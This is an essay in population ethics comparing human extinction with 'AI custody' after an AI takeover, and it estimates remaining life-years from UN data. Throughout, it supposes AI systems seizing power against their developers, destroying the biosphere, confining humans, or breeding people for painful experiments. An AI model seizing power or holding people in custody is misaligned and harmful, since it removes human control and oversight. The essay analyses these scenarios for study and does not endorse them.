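# AI custody versus human extinction: the difference for people alive today

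## AI custody, extinction and the views that compare them

In an AI takeover, AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power from humans. The people alive at the time could then either all die (extinction) or survive under the lasting power of an AI they cannot overrule (AI custody). Humans in custody lose control of their collective future, and in stricter forms of custody, individuals cannot direct their daily lives either.

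How much worse extinction is than custody depends on who counts morally. If everyone who might ever live counts, both outcomes may lose most of what the future could have held, and the difference between them depends largely on how many descendants the AI would allow. If only people who are alive now or who will exist regardless count, the difference is mainly that extinction would cut their lives short.

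Public debate tends to treat the two outcomes as one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) became more robust, and added that if they did, "most people could die". "Could" leaves open the possibility that people lose control and survive.

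### Two pictures of life after a takeover

AIs could cause human extinction without hating humans. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a scenario in which AIs hold all power and expand their industry as fast as they can. The expansion boils the oceans or strips the biosphere for energy and material, and people die because their habitat is destroyed.

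Custody could begin with the same expansion and ruined planet, but with the AI keeping humans alive in a shelter, perhaps because it cares about them a little or because another party would reward it for doing so. People in the shelter eat, talk and grow old, but have no say over anything outside it. The essay estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach.

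The shelter is only one form of custody. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including two that show how much life under an AI's power could vary. In "Zookeeper", an omnipotent AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Benevolent Dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society under strict rules, and most people think this is good. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, predicts a still more comfortable future in which humanity will probably survive without power but with any quality of life that fairly meagre resources can support.

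Researchers disagree about whether an AI takeover would lead to custody or extinction. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. The guess in the Redwood essay is that a takeover would end in extinction about one time in four. Much of the dispute is about whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would keep them alive. The essay argues that this would take so few of the AI's resources that even a tiny motivation would be enough. One commenter replied that a billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be a whole galaxy, and that an AI with a mild liking for humans might value that galaxy more.

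### Welfare and the quality weight

Comparing a life in the shelter with no life at all requires some measure of how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers call this "welfare" or "well-being". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), a person's welfare over a period of time is positive if the good things in it outweigh the bad, zero if they exactly cancel, and negative if the bad outweigh the good. Philosophers disagree about which things are good for a person. Hedonists count only pleasant experience, while preferentialists hold that it is good for people to get what they want, even if they never find out.

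A life worth living is above zero on this scale. Greaves notes in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about populations of different sizes, that theorists generally set zero at that threshold. This threshold is lower than the phrase "barely worth living" may suggest. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) stress in *Population Ethics* that a person whose life is just above it still has reason to be glad to be alive. So life in custody could be far worse than a free life and still be better than no life.

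The quality weight measures how good a year of life is for the person living it. An ordinary free year has a weight of 1, a year no better than being dead has a weight of 0, and a year worse than being dead has a negative weight. Ten years at a weight of 0.6 are worth six ordinary years to the person who lives them. Health economists use a similar method when they compare treatments by quality-adjusted life-years. Bostrom applies it to AI, giving one weight to life before superintelligence and another to life after it. His weights are all positive, but a comparison with custody must allow for negative ones, since an AI with total power over people could also make their lives worse than death.

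### Impersonal and person-affecting views

An impersonal view counts everyone who would ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice. The simplest version is the total view, which values a world by multiplying the number of people by their average welfare. Chappell and colleagues compare a world of 100 people at welfare level 10 with a world of 200 people at level 5. Each contains 1,000 units of welfare, so on the total view they are equally good. On this view, adding a happy person improves the world, just as making an existing person happier does.

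A person-affecting view rejects that last step. It holds that an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects certain people, and that adding new happy people does not make it better. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". The view usually rests on two claims. The first is that nothing can be better unless it is better for somebody. The second is that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing, because a person who never exists is not there to be worse off.

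Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* gives an example of how much the two approaches can differ. A donor has $4,500. Giving it to a malaria charity would save one child, who would live 70 more good years. Giving it to a group that works against nuclear catastrophe would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Thornley supposes that survival would lead to a hundred quadrillion (10¹⁷) good lives of about 70 years each, so the second donation would add 700 expected years of good life, ten times as many as the first. Nearly all of those 700 years would go to people who might never exist, so a donor with a person-affecting view can disregard them and save the child.

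Person-affecting views differ over which people count, and two of them matter most for custody. Presentism counts only the people alive when the choice is made. Necessitarianism counts only people who exist at some time whichever option the chooser takes, so it includes a baby who will be born next month in any case but not one who will be born only if humanity survives.

Neither view is popular among specialists. Greaves calls theories of this kind deeply implausible, partly because a presentist must be indifferent between a blissful life and a hellish one for people not yet born. People who reject these theories can still use the comparison they yield, because on an impersonal view the total loss includes the loss to people already here as well as the loss to others.

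### The custody-extinction gap

The custody-extinction gap is the value of custody minus the value of extinction for the people counted. A product of four factors gives its size:

**gap = people counted × share spared × average years each survivor has left × quality weight**

The answer comes out in life-years of ordinary free quality, a life-year being one year lived by one person.

The first factor, people counted, depends on the choice between presentism, necessitarianism and an impersonal view. The second, the share spared, is the fraction of those people who survive into custody. An AI might keep bodies alive but rewrite the minds in them, and *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* classes that as death if the change is made without informed consent and turns someone into an extremely different person. The third factor is the time survivors have left under custody, which may be longer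 or shorter than they would have had otherwise. The fourth is the weight of an average year of that time.

A hypothetical village has 100 people, each with 40 years left to live. Bostrom also uses 40 years for the whole world, based on a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73 and a median age of a little over 30.

| What custody is like for the village | Calculation | Gap in life-years |
|---|---|---|
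| Everyone survives, and life is as good as before | 100 × 1 × 40 × 1 | 4,000 |
| Everyone survives, and each year is half as good | 100 × 1 × 40 × 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Half survive, and each year is half as good | 100 × 0.5 × 40 × 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Everyone survives, and life is no better than being dead | 100 × 1 × 40 × 0 | 0 |
| Everyone survives, and life is worse than being dead | 100 × 1 × 40 × −0.25 | −1,000 |

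Halving the share of people spared has the same effect on the total as halving the quality of each year. Only the quality weight can be negative, so as long as somebody survives, its sign determines whether custody is better than extinction for the people counted. The other three factors affect only the size of the difference.

The average number of years left should be taken over the survivors, not the whole village. If the AI spares the 50 youngest villagers, who each have 60 years left, the gap at full quality is 3,000 life-years, but the village-wide average of 40 would give 2,000. The quality weight must be averaged over years, not people. Suppose one survivor has 60 years left at a weight of 1 and another has 20 years left at a weight of 0. Together they have the equivalent of 60 ordinary years. Averaging their two weights to 0.5 and multiplying by 80 years would give only 40. The correct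 average weight is 60 divided by 80, or 0.75.

### Why possible future people drop out

Now suppose that the village, if it survives, will have a million descendants who live 70 good years each. An impersonal view adds their 70 million life-years to the villagers' 4,000, which then make up less than 0.01% of the total. On either person-affecting view, the total is still 4,000. Presentism excludes the descendants because they are not alive when the choice is made. Necessitarianism excludes them because they would never exist if the village died out, and it counts only people who exist whichever way the choice goes.

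The real proportions are more lopsided. Thornley imagines ten billion people per century for the billion years in which Earth might stay habitable, or 10¹⁷ lives. That is more than twelve million possible future people for each of the roughly eight billion alive now. In an impersonal sum, almost any assumption about those future people outweighs everything else: whether the AI lets humans have children, how many people it lets live at once, or how long it keeps them in custody. These assumptions affect a person-affecting sum only through the people it counts. For instance, if parents in custody suffer because the AI forbids them grandchildren, that suffering lowers the quality weight of the parents' years.

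### Extinction as zero, and the badness of death

The formula sets extinction at zero, meaning that no life is still to come. This is not a welfare level for the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they have none, any more than a bag of concrete does, because only something capable of faring well or badly can be at zero. The formula compares whole lives. A villager aged 30 has already lived 30 years. With 40 years of custody at a weight of 0.5, that life contains those 30 years plus the equivalent of 20 more; with extinction, it contains only the 30. The past is the same in both cases and cancels, leaving a difference of 20. The zero also leaves out any pain in dying, so a slow and agonising extinction would fall below zero and widen the gap.

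All this assumes that death is bad for a person because of the good life it takes away, a view philosophers call deprivationism. The ancient philosopher Epicurus held instead that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation. He argued that death "is nothing to us" because the dead have no sensations, and while we exist our death has not yet come. If Epicurus was right, a painless extinction would harm nobody, and no one would be worse off for missing the 4,000 life-years in the village.

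Deprivationists answer that an event can be good or bad for us because of what it prevents. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even if it brings no pleasure, and being unconscious through a joyous occasion is bad for the person who misses it. The encyclopedia's example is Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 prosperous years followed by five years of suffering. Her death is bad for her because her life as a whole contains less good than it would have if she had lived. If those 25 years would instead have been wretched enough, and the last five only mildly good, her death would be good for her by the same reasoning. A negative quality weight represents this second case.

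Epicureans can still ask when Hilda is worse off, since she no longer exists to suffer the loss. Some deprivationists reply that there need be no such time. On their view, calling her death bad for her means comparing two whole lives, one of 25 years and one of 55, a comparison that does not require her to be in any condition after she dies. The custody-extinction gap is the same comparison, made for everyone counted.

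## Who counts: people alive now, and people who will exist whatever is chosen

The difference between AI custody and extinction depends on how many people are counted. Presentists count people alive now, and necessitarians count people who will exist whatever is chosen. Their counts are nearly the same for a choice made today, but for a takeover in 2035, seen from 2026, they can differ by more than a billion people.

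### The two definitions

*Future Generations* (Arrhenius 2000), a doctoral thesis on population ethics, defines strict presentism in two clauses. Under one clause, an outcome is better overall than another if it is better in regard to the welfare of the people alive at the time, and the two are equally good if they do not differ in that regard. The other clause covers an easy case, in which everyone alive is equally well off in one outcome and better off there than in the other. The first outcome is then better in regard to their welfare. Neither clause specifies whether to add up people's welfare, average it or combine it in some other way. The formula for the custody-extinction gap adds it up, as Greaves does when testing these views.

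Strict necessitarianism has the same two clauses, with "necessary people" in place of people alive now. A person is necessary if she exists under every option, and contingent if she exists under some options but not others. Whether she is necessary depends on the particular choice, not on how important she is. A child is contingent when her parents decide whether to have her, and necessary in every choice anyone makes after her birth.

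Everyone alive at the time of a choice is necessary, because no option can undo their existence. So for any one choice, a necessitarian counts everyone a presentist counts, and perhaps some people not yet born. Thornley calls the people a view leaves out "extra".

According to *Week 3*, a set of University of Oxford seminar notes, presentism suits someone who thinks of morality as a club of contemporaries. Necessitarians, by contrast, start from the idea that morality is about how we treat the people who will exist whatever we choose.

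Presentism has few serious defenders, if any, according to Greaves. Narveson's early work sounds presentist in places, but Arrhenius concludes that Narveson was not a strict presentist. Necessitarianism has slightly more support. David Heyd advocated it in 1992, and Peter Singer has discussed it sympathetically, as the "prior existence view", without endorsing it. Actualism, a related and more popular view, counts everyone who ever actually exists. Under actualism, the size of the gap between custody and extinction depends on which one happens, because people born in custody would count only if custody came about.

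### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose an AI takes over in 2035. Ana is alive in 2026. Ben is born in 2030 if AI development continues, because his parents meet while building a data centre. If governments halt AI development in 2026, his parents never meet. Cleo is born in 2040 only if the AI keeps humans in custody and lets them have children.

In custody, Ana would live 40 years after the takeover, Ben would live 70, and Cleo would live 70 from her birth. Each year has a quality weight of 0.5, so compared with extinction, custody is worth 20 ordinary years to Ana and 35 to Ben. An impersonal view adds 35 for Cleo.

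| Who is choosing | Options | People counted | Gap in life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A presentist in 2026 | Custody or extinction, with or without a halt | Ana | 20 |
| A presentist in 2035 | Custody or extinction | Ana and Ben | 55 |
| A necessitarian in 2026 or 2035 | Custody or extinction | Ana and Ben | 55 |
| A necessitarian in 2026 | Custody, extinction or a halt | Ana | 20 |
| Someone with an impersonal view | Any of these | Ana, Ben and Cleo | 90 |

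The presentist's answer changes because Ben is born between the two dates, and the necessitarian's changes because a halt becomes possible. If custody and extinction are the only options, Ben exists either way, since he is five when the AI takes over. If a halt is also possible, he never exists under that option, so he becomes contingent. The necessitarian then leaves his 35 years out of the comparison between custody and extinction as well, even though neither of those outcomes has changed.

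Cleo does not count for any of these presentists or necessitarians. She would count for all of them if the choice came after her birth. If the AI were still deciding in 2045 whether to keep its captives alive, Cleo would be five, with most of her life at stake.

### Small events change who is born

The example assumes that history is exactly the same under custody and extinction until 2035. Few real choices made in 2026 would leave the next nine years unchanged.

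Who a person is depends on her genes, and those depend on who her parents are and when they conceive her. A major policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they go to bed, so it also changes which children they have. Arrhenius asks doubters whether they would have been born if the First World War had never happened. Much smaller events can have the same effect. *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) discusses driving to the movies, which alters the traffic and therefore when other people conceive and who is born. *The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) likewise holds that many everyday actions have major long-term consequences that nobody can foresee.

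Once the effects of a worldwide halt to AI development, or a serious change in how companies pursue it, had spread, nearly every child conceived would be different from the one who would otherwise have been conceived. This would be true even if the parents would have met anyway. For a necessitarian, who counts only people who will exist whatever is chosen, the unborn people who count today are therefore mostly those already in the womb.

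That is a small group. INED's *All countries*, the French demographic institute's table of United Nations projections, gives a world population of 8.3 billion in 2026 and 16 births per 1,000 people, or about 133 million births a year. Nine months of births come to 100 million, 1.2% of the people alive. If the effects of the choice took another year to reach every couple, the figure would rise to about 230 million, still under 3%. So for choices made today, the two views count nearly the same people.

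Presentism and necessitarianism give different counts when the choice comes later. Suppose someone in 2026 wants to know how much will be at stake in 2035, when either custody or extinction could still happen. A necessitarian includes everyone born by then, because they will exist whichever outcome follows, but a presentist who counts only the people of 2026 leaves out anyone born later. At the 2026 rate of 133 million births a year, the people left out would number about 530 million by 2030 and 1.2 billion by 2035. They would be roughly one in eight of the people alive at a takeover in 2035, all of them children under ten, with more years ahead of them than most.

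A necessitarian could count these children even in choices made today by not requiring that the very same child exist in every outcome. Thornley calls person-affecting views "narrow" if they treat two possible people as the same only when they are literally the same person, and "wide" if they also pair up different people. If the choice is between creating a healthy child and creating a different, unhealthy one, someone with a wide view pairs the two children and says that we must create the healthy one, while someone with a narrow view says that either choice is permissible. Meacham's account in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* is wide and pairs as many people as possible.

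On a wide form of necessitarianism, Ben counts even though a different policy would replace him with another baby, because that baby stands in for him. Most of the 1.2 billion therefore count from the start. Most children born in custody after 2035 would still not count, since extinction would leave no births to match with theirs.

### Custody without children

Strict presentists and necessitarians do not count descendants. Choosing in 2035, they would therefore be indifferent between custody in which the AI prevents all births and custody in which thousands of happy generations follow Cleo's, as long as Ana and Ben live equally well in both. In either case, the gap between custody and extinction is 55 life-years.

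A ban on births could still make life worse for Ana and Ben, even if they didn't want children. The old would have no younger people around them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we value depends on our confidence that others will live on after us, so people who knew they were the last would find many of their activities pointless. If these effects lowered the average weight of Ana's and Ben's years from 0.5 to 0.4, the gap would shrink from 55 life-years to 44, and on these views that loss of 11 is the only harm the ban would do.

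Many people find this hard to accept. Thornley describes an even starker case, in which everyone alive will have a wonderful life, but there will be no future generations unless I scratch my finger, which would hurt slightly. On many person-affecting views, I must not scratch it, or at least need not, however many wonderful lives would follow.

A presentist can soften the position by using future people as a tie-breaker. In a version Arrhenius describes, we first compare outcomes for the people alive now, and consider everyone else only if those people fare equally well in both outcomes. Custody with happy descendants is then better than custody without them, but the gap between custody and extinction does not change. The tie-breaker does not help in the finger case, because even a slight pain to someone alive settles the matter.

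Also counting people whose existence depends on the choice would change the comparison. The economist Partha Dasgupta suggested giving the living standards of existing people twice the weight of potential people's. But when potential people outnumber existing ones by millions to one, halving their weight makes little difference. Arrhenius points out that for any finite multiplier, a large enough future population with lives barely worth living will outweigh the people alive now. Counting potential people, even at a reduced weight, therefore leads to something close to an impersonal view of custody, in which the number of descendants matters most.

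Some philosophers hold that human extinction is bad only because of how it comes about: the fear and pain people go through, and the lives it cuts short. They give no weight to the absence of future generations. Narveson, for instance, saw nothing wrong with humanity ending if everyone freely chose not to have children. On this view, an AI that killed everyone with engineered viruses would do something terrible, while an AI that persuaded everyone by honest argument to remain childless might do nothing bad, even though both would leave the planet without humans. An AI that sterilised people by force would fall in between, since it would override their wishes but not shorten their lives.

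Other philosophers believe that extinction involves a further loss, such as the loss of later generations' happiness or the end of art and science. That belief widens the gap between extinction and custody only if custody would avoid the loss. If people in custody had no children, custody would only postpone the loss by about a lifetime.

### Answers that change with the date

Presentists give Ben no weight in 2026 and full weight in 2035. Suppose that in 2026 a government could accept an arrangement that gives Ana one extra year of ordinary life but makes Ben's 70 years in custody no better than being dead. A presentist would accept it, since Ana gains a year and Ben does not yet count. From 2030 onwards, the same presentist would regard it as a loss of 34 life-years, even though Ben's birth and the arrangement's effect on him were foreseeable in 2026.

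Presentists can reply that our duties often depend on our position in time. Parents owe their daughter things that they did not owe anyone before she was born, and if morality covers only people who are alive at the same time, then whom it covers changes as people are born and die. This explains why the answer changes over time, but it is a less convincing reason to ignore a child whom everyone expects to be born.

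Arrhenius gives the example of an action that affects only people who will live 300 years from now and makes their lives much better. A presentist has to call this action neutral. In defence, a presentist could compare only complete futures, which always include some people alive today. Arrhenius doubts that this restriction makes sense, because the only relevant difference is what happens to the people living 300 years from now. Even with the restriction, the action is still neutral for a presentist if it leaves everyone alive today exactly as well off as before.

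The 300-year case makes presentism less credible in general, but it has little bearing on custody and extinction, which would affect living people directly. The change between 2026 and 2035 raises the gap in the example from 20 life-years to 55, so any presentist estimate needs a date. That change would reverse the ranking only if custody were good for one age group and bad for another, for example if the AI treated adults well and children cruelly.

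### Answers that change with the options

The necessitarian's trouble with the halt can be made worse. Greaves objects that an extra option can reverse a necessitarian's ranking of two others, and the University of Oxford notes put numbers on such a case. Applied to Ana and Ben, it could look like this:

| Option | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Custody that favours Ana | 10 | 1 |
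| Custody that treats both alike | 9 | 9 |
| A halt to AI development | Any level | Never exists |

If the two kinds of custody are the only options, Ana and Ben will both exist whatever is chosen, so both count, and equal treatment gives more total welfare, 18 units against 11. If a halt is also possible, Ben might never exist, so only Ana counts, and favouring her is better, by 10 units to 9. Ben then loses eight units of welfare so that Ana can gain one, even if nobody ends up choosing the halt.

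Some philosophers, including Meacham, think a ranking can rightly depend on which options are available. Their critics answer that this leads to circular rankings, where pairwise comparisons put the second outcome above the first, the third above the second, and the first above the third. Necessitarians can reply that the circle never appears within a single choice, since each comparison belongs to a different set of options. Another worry is practical, because we seldom know exactly what our options are. The reply in the University of Oxford notes is to treat this like any other uncertainty and work with probabilities.

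Person-affecting theorists could try to repair the view with a better rule for contingent people. Thornley, in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, argues that no such rule will be satisfactory. Suppose we can create Amy with a barely good life at level 1, or Bobby with a wonderful life at level 100. On a narrow view, either is permissible. Now add the option of creating both of them at level 10. Narrow theorists have to accept at least one of these conclusions:

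- Creating Amy alone is still permissible, even though creating both would be better for her and would give Bobby a good life as well.
- Creating both is permissible, even though it reduces Bobby from 100 to 10 in order to add a mediocre life.
- Only creating Bobby is permissible, so adding an option that we must not choose has made it wrong to create Amy alone.

Thornley compares the last conclusion to an old joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears there is also cherry, and says in that case he will have the blueberry. Defenders say the new option matters because Amy at level 1 is now worse off than she could have been. But, as Thornley replies, switching to Bobby does nothing for Amy, who then never exists. Thornley argues that wide views face a similar set of unattractive choices in another case.

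These puzzles about Amy and Bobby count against person-affecting views in general. They don't affect the gap between custody and extinction, because it measures years of life for people who already exist. The halt does affect the gap, but less than the example suggests. For choices made today, a narrow necessitarian already excludes nearly everyone in Ben's position, because small changes in circumstances affect who is conceived. Once a takeover is under way, a halt is no longer possible, so everyone alive counts.

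### Misery among people who need not exist

In Arrhenius's Energy Policy Case, a country can adopt an energy system that makes its present citizens slightly better off. The waste will make later people's lives miserable, but those people will exist only if the country adopts the system. Otherwise, different people will live there and have very good lives. Strict presentists and necessitarians have to recommend the energy system, however many people it makes miserable.

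Custody could take the same form. Suppose the AI keeps Ana and Ben in reasonable comfort but breeds a billion people for painful experiments. Each lives for 70 years at a weight of −0.5, or −35 life-years per person and −35 billion in total. On the strict views, custody still beats extinction by 55 life-years.

Most people drawn to person-affecting views want to avoid this, and many do so by treating good and bad lives differently. On an asymmetric view, the misery of extra people gives us a reason not to create them, but their happiness gives us no reason to create them. The billion victims then count in full, and custody is far worse than extinction. Pummer (2024) develops a view of this kind in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, on which reasons for and against an act depend wholly on what could be said from the points of view of particular individuals.

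The asymmetry needs a justification, however. If existing is never better for a happy person than not existing, it is unclear how existing can be worse for a miserable one. Heyd rejects the asymmetry for this reason. Arrhenius objects that if we must add either a group of people with barely good lives or an equally large group with excellent lives, the asymmetry gives us no reason to prefer the excellent lives.

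Asymmetric views also differ on whether happy extra lives can make up for miserable ones. Thornley calls a view "very hard" if they cannot and "hard" if they can, though even on a hard view happy extra lives cannot justify harming people who already count. The difference could decide whether custody is better than extinction. In the village example, custody at half quality is worth 2,000 life-years to the people already there. Suppose they have a million descendants in custody, and one in every thousand has a life worth −35, for a total of −35,000. If the 999,000 happy lives cannot offset that total, custody is much worse than extinction. If they can, the descendants count for nothing overall, and custody is better by the villagers' 2,000 life-years.

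This objection therefore affects more than the general credibility of the strict views. Anyone who accepts the asymmetry has to ask what custody would be like for people born into it, and the answer can reverse the ranking of custody and extinction. The asymmetry also changes the comparison between custody with and without children. On a strict view the two are equal, apart from their effects on the people counted. On an asymmetric view, the children's own lives can never add to the value of custody but can reduce it, so a ban on births may be the safer form of custody.

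### Thornley's dilemma

Person-affecting views are attractive partly because they avoid some unwelcome results of the total view. The total view may require us to give up wonderful lives to create a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Thornley argues that person-affecting theorists cannot avoid such results without giving up what made their view attractive.

In the argument's imaginary operation, a surgeon divides a woman's brain and puts each half into an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, both have her memories and character, and her stream of consciousness continues in each. The woman's life will have a welfare of 80 without the operation. If she has it, she will have 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty will each have 100 afterwards.

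If Lefty and Righty are extra people, only the woman's own 80 and 70 count, and the operation seems to be a mistake even though it looks good for her. If only Lefty had survived, she would have had a wonderful future in every way that matters, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could make her worse off. As the philosopher Derek Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Someone who opposes the operation on person-affecting grounds is ignoring what is good for the one person who exists either way.

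If Lefty and Righty are not extra, their welfare counts in full. Suppose everyone could either have a wonderful life or split at the start into many people with lives barely worth living. If we add up welfare, splitting is better once there are enough of these people. Thornley calls this Repugnant Fission and finds it about as bad as the result that person-affecting theorists wanted to avoid.

Counting Lefty and Righty at half weight does not solve the problem. It implies that we should prefer an unsplit life of 80 to a life of 10 before the split and 60 each for Lefty and Righty after it, which would be worth only 70. But a split that gave Lefty 90 and Righty 10 would seem better for the woman than the unsplit life, because the years before the split and Lefty's life alone come to 100. Giving them 60 each is better still, since it is more equal and the total is higher.

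An online commenter on Thornley's paper argued that Repugnant Fission is not worse for anyone. The commenter compared it to giving one person an extraordinarily long life that is barely good at each moment, instead of a shorter, wonderful one. If that seems wrong, the commenter said, the fault may lie in how we add up welfare within a life rather than in person-affecting views. Thornley accepts that each original person may be better off, but asks us to consider the people living after the split as well. Each of them has a mediocre life and is connected, in every way that might matter, to someone who could have had a wonderful one.

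Since people do not split, the dilemma mainly affects how much confidence anyone should have in person-affecting views. If an AI copied the minds of the people it kept, the dilemma would also affect the gap itself. A thousand copies of Ana, each with 40 years at a weight of 0.5, would be worth 20,000 life-years if they all counted, and 20 if only one did. The reader's comparison with a very long life applies even without copying, because the formula for the gap adds up years in the same way. Ten thousand years of custody at a weight of 0.01 equal 100 ordinary years, more than twice what Ana would get from 40 years of freedom.

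## How much life everyone alive has left

If death rates stay at their 2026 levels, the people alive in mid-2026 have about 372 billion years of life left, or 45 years each on average. For a presentist, who counts only people alive now, that would be the difference between custody and extinction if an AI took over now, spared everyone, and left lifespans and quality of life unchanged. If quality of life fell, each 0.1 reduction in its weight (where 1 means as good as before) would shrink the difference by 37 billion life-years.

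### Adding up the years

The calculation uses the number of people of each age and the number of years they can expect to live. Both come from *World Population Prospects 2024*, the UN Population Division's official estimates and projections. Visic's *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries* lists the projected population for 1 July 2026 by five-year age group. GeoRank, a statistics website, reproduces the 2026 life table, which shows the average age at death for people who have reached a given age.

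For example, there are 596 million people aged 30 to 34. Their average age is about 32.5, and people of that age can expect to live to a little over 78. That leaves them about 45.7 years each, or 27 billion years together. The total is the sum of the same calculation for all 21 age groups, which the table merges into four.

| Age | People (billions) | Average years left | Life-years left (billions) | Share of all life-years |
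|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 3.29 | 64.4 | 212.0 | 57% |
| 25 to 49 | 2.85 | 41.6 | 118.7 | 32% |
| 50 to 64 | 1.27 | 24.0 | 30.7 | 8% |
| 65 and over | 0.88 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 3% |
| Everyone | 8.30 | 44.8 | 372.0 | 100% |

People under 25 are 40% of the world's population but have 57% of its remaining years of life. Children under five have 47 billion years left in total, more than four times as many as people aged 65 and over, even though the older group has about 240 million more people.

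*Average Remaining Lifetimes Can Increase as Human Populations Age* (Sanderson and Scherbov, 2005) points out that the number of years a person of median age can still expect to live is also the median number of years left in the population. The world's median age in 2026 is 31.1, and people of that age can expect to live to 78.1. So half of everyone alive has at least 47 years left, which fits an average of 45.

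A single life table for the whole world slightly overstates the years that children have left. Africa has 19% of the world's people but about 36% of its births, and life expectancy there is 64.4 years, according to INED. Weighting each region's life expectancy by its births gives a life expectancy at birth of about 72 years, compared with 73.8 in the world table. Subtracting two years for everyone under 25 would lower the total years left to everyone alive by less than 2%.

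Necessitarians also count the roughly 100 million people in the womb. At 73.8 years each, they add about 7 billion life-years, or 2%.

### Why a common shortcut gives too low a total

A quicker method is to subtract people's average age from life expectancy at birth. For 2026, 73.8 minus 34.3 leaves 39.5 years each, or 328 billion years in all, which is 44 billion too few.

Subtracting people's ages from life expectancy at birth underestimates how long they have left, because that life expectancy includes people who die young, and everyone alive has already survived some of the risks of dying young. A newborn can expect to live to 73.8, a five-year-old to 76.4 and an 80-year-old to 88.5. For the 80-year-old, the subtraction gives minus 6.2 years instead of 8.5. Averaged over everyone alive, the expected age at death is about 79, more than five years later than for a newborn.

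In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Lewis estimated what people already alive would lose through extinction, and knew of no earlier attempt to do so. Lewis used the shortcut of subtracting the mean age, 38, from life expectancy, 70.5. Multiplying the remaining 32.5 years by 7.6 billion people gave 247 billion life-years, though Lewis described the calculation as naive.

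The mean age of 38 is too high. The UN's age groups give a mean of 34.3 for 2026, and the mean in 2018 must have been lower because the world's population has been getting older for decades. GeoRank, which uses different data, puts the median age at 22.5 in 1960 and 31.6 now. Lewis's life expectancy was also too low, since the UN series gives 72.4 for 2018. With a life expectancy of 72.4 and a mean age of 34.3, the shortcut would have given at least 38 years per person, or 290 billion years in total. Adding the roughly five years per person that the shortcut misses raises the total to about 330 billion.

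Population growth therefore explains only a small part of the difference between 247 billion and 372 billion. The average rose by 12.3 years per person, of which the shortcut accounts for 5.3, the mean age for 3.7 and life expectancy for 3.3. Only 1.4 of the 3.3 years from life expectancy reflect a real improvement since 2018.

Bostrom's average of 40 years comes closer, giving 332 billion life-years for today's population. Bostrom also uses subtraction, but subtracts the median age instead of the mean. The median is about three years lower because a minority of very old people pull up the mean, so using it happens to cancel part of the shortcut's error. Bostrom then rounds down. For most purposes 40 is close enough, although it leaves out about one life-year in nine.

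### Medical progress and an ageing population

Even the full calculation assumes that medicine will not improve. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at 15* (2025) explains that this kind of life expectancy applies one year's death rates to the rest of a person's life. For a girl who is ten in 2026, the calculation uses the 2026 death rate for 70-year-olds as her risk of dying at 70, in 2086.

Life expectancy is calculated as if current death rates will continue, which can mislead in both directions. World life expectancy fell from 72.6 years in 2019 to 70.9 in 2021, a figure that treated the death rates of the Covid-19 pandemic as permanent, and was back at 72.6 a year later. Over longer periods it has risen, gaining 7.4 years since 2000, when it was 66.4, or nearly three years per decade. Part of that rise came from fewer deaths in early childhood, which no longer helps anyone past that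 age.

Suppose each future decade adds one year to the age at which people die. Someone with 45 years left would gain 4.5 years over that time, then almost half a year more during those 4.5 years, ending up with 50. The world total would rise to about 410 billion years. At two years per decade, the rate Sanderson and Scherbov assumed for life expectancy in Germany, Japan and the United States, the average would be 56 years and the total about 465 billion. Young people would gain most because they have the longest time to benefit.

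Whether these extra years count toward the gap between custody and extinction depends on what happens in custody. If the AI stopped medical research but kept existing hospitals running, 372 billion years would be a fair estimate. The AI might also lengthen or shorten lives far more than ordinary medicine could.

But as the share of older people grows, the average person has fewer years left, unless longer lives make up for it. Sanderson and Scherbov forecast both patterns. In Japan, they expected the median age to rise from 41.3 in 2000 to 55.0 in 2040, and the years left at that age to fall from 41.1 to 35.0. In Germany, they expected the median age to rise only slightly between 2050 and 2090, from 51.9 to 52.6, and the years left at that age to rise from 37.1 to 43.5.

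### A takeover in 2035

If the takeover comes in 2035, the people alive in 2026 will have lived about 72 billion of their 372 billion remaining years, allowing for deaths in the meantime, and will have 300 billion left. The 1.2 billion children born in between would add roughly 85 billion.

A presentist looking ahead from 2026 would put the gap between custody and extinction at 300 billion life-years, if everyone is spared and lives as well as before. A presentist in 2035 would put it at about 385 billion, as would a necessitarian comparing only custody and extinction in that year. Children born between 2026 and 2035 account for more than a fifth of the 2035 total, well above their share of the population.

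### Discounting later years

These totals count a year of life in 2080 as much as a year in 2027. Economists often give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, each year counts for about 3% less than the one before it, so a year of life 24 years from now counts about half as much as one today. At that rate, 45 more years of life count as much as about 25 years without discounting.

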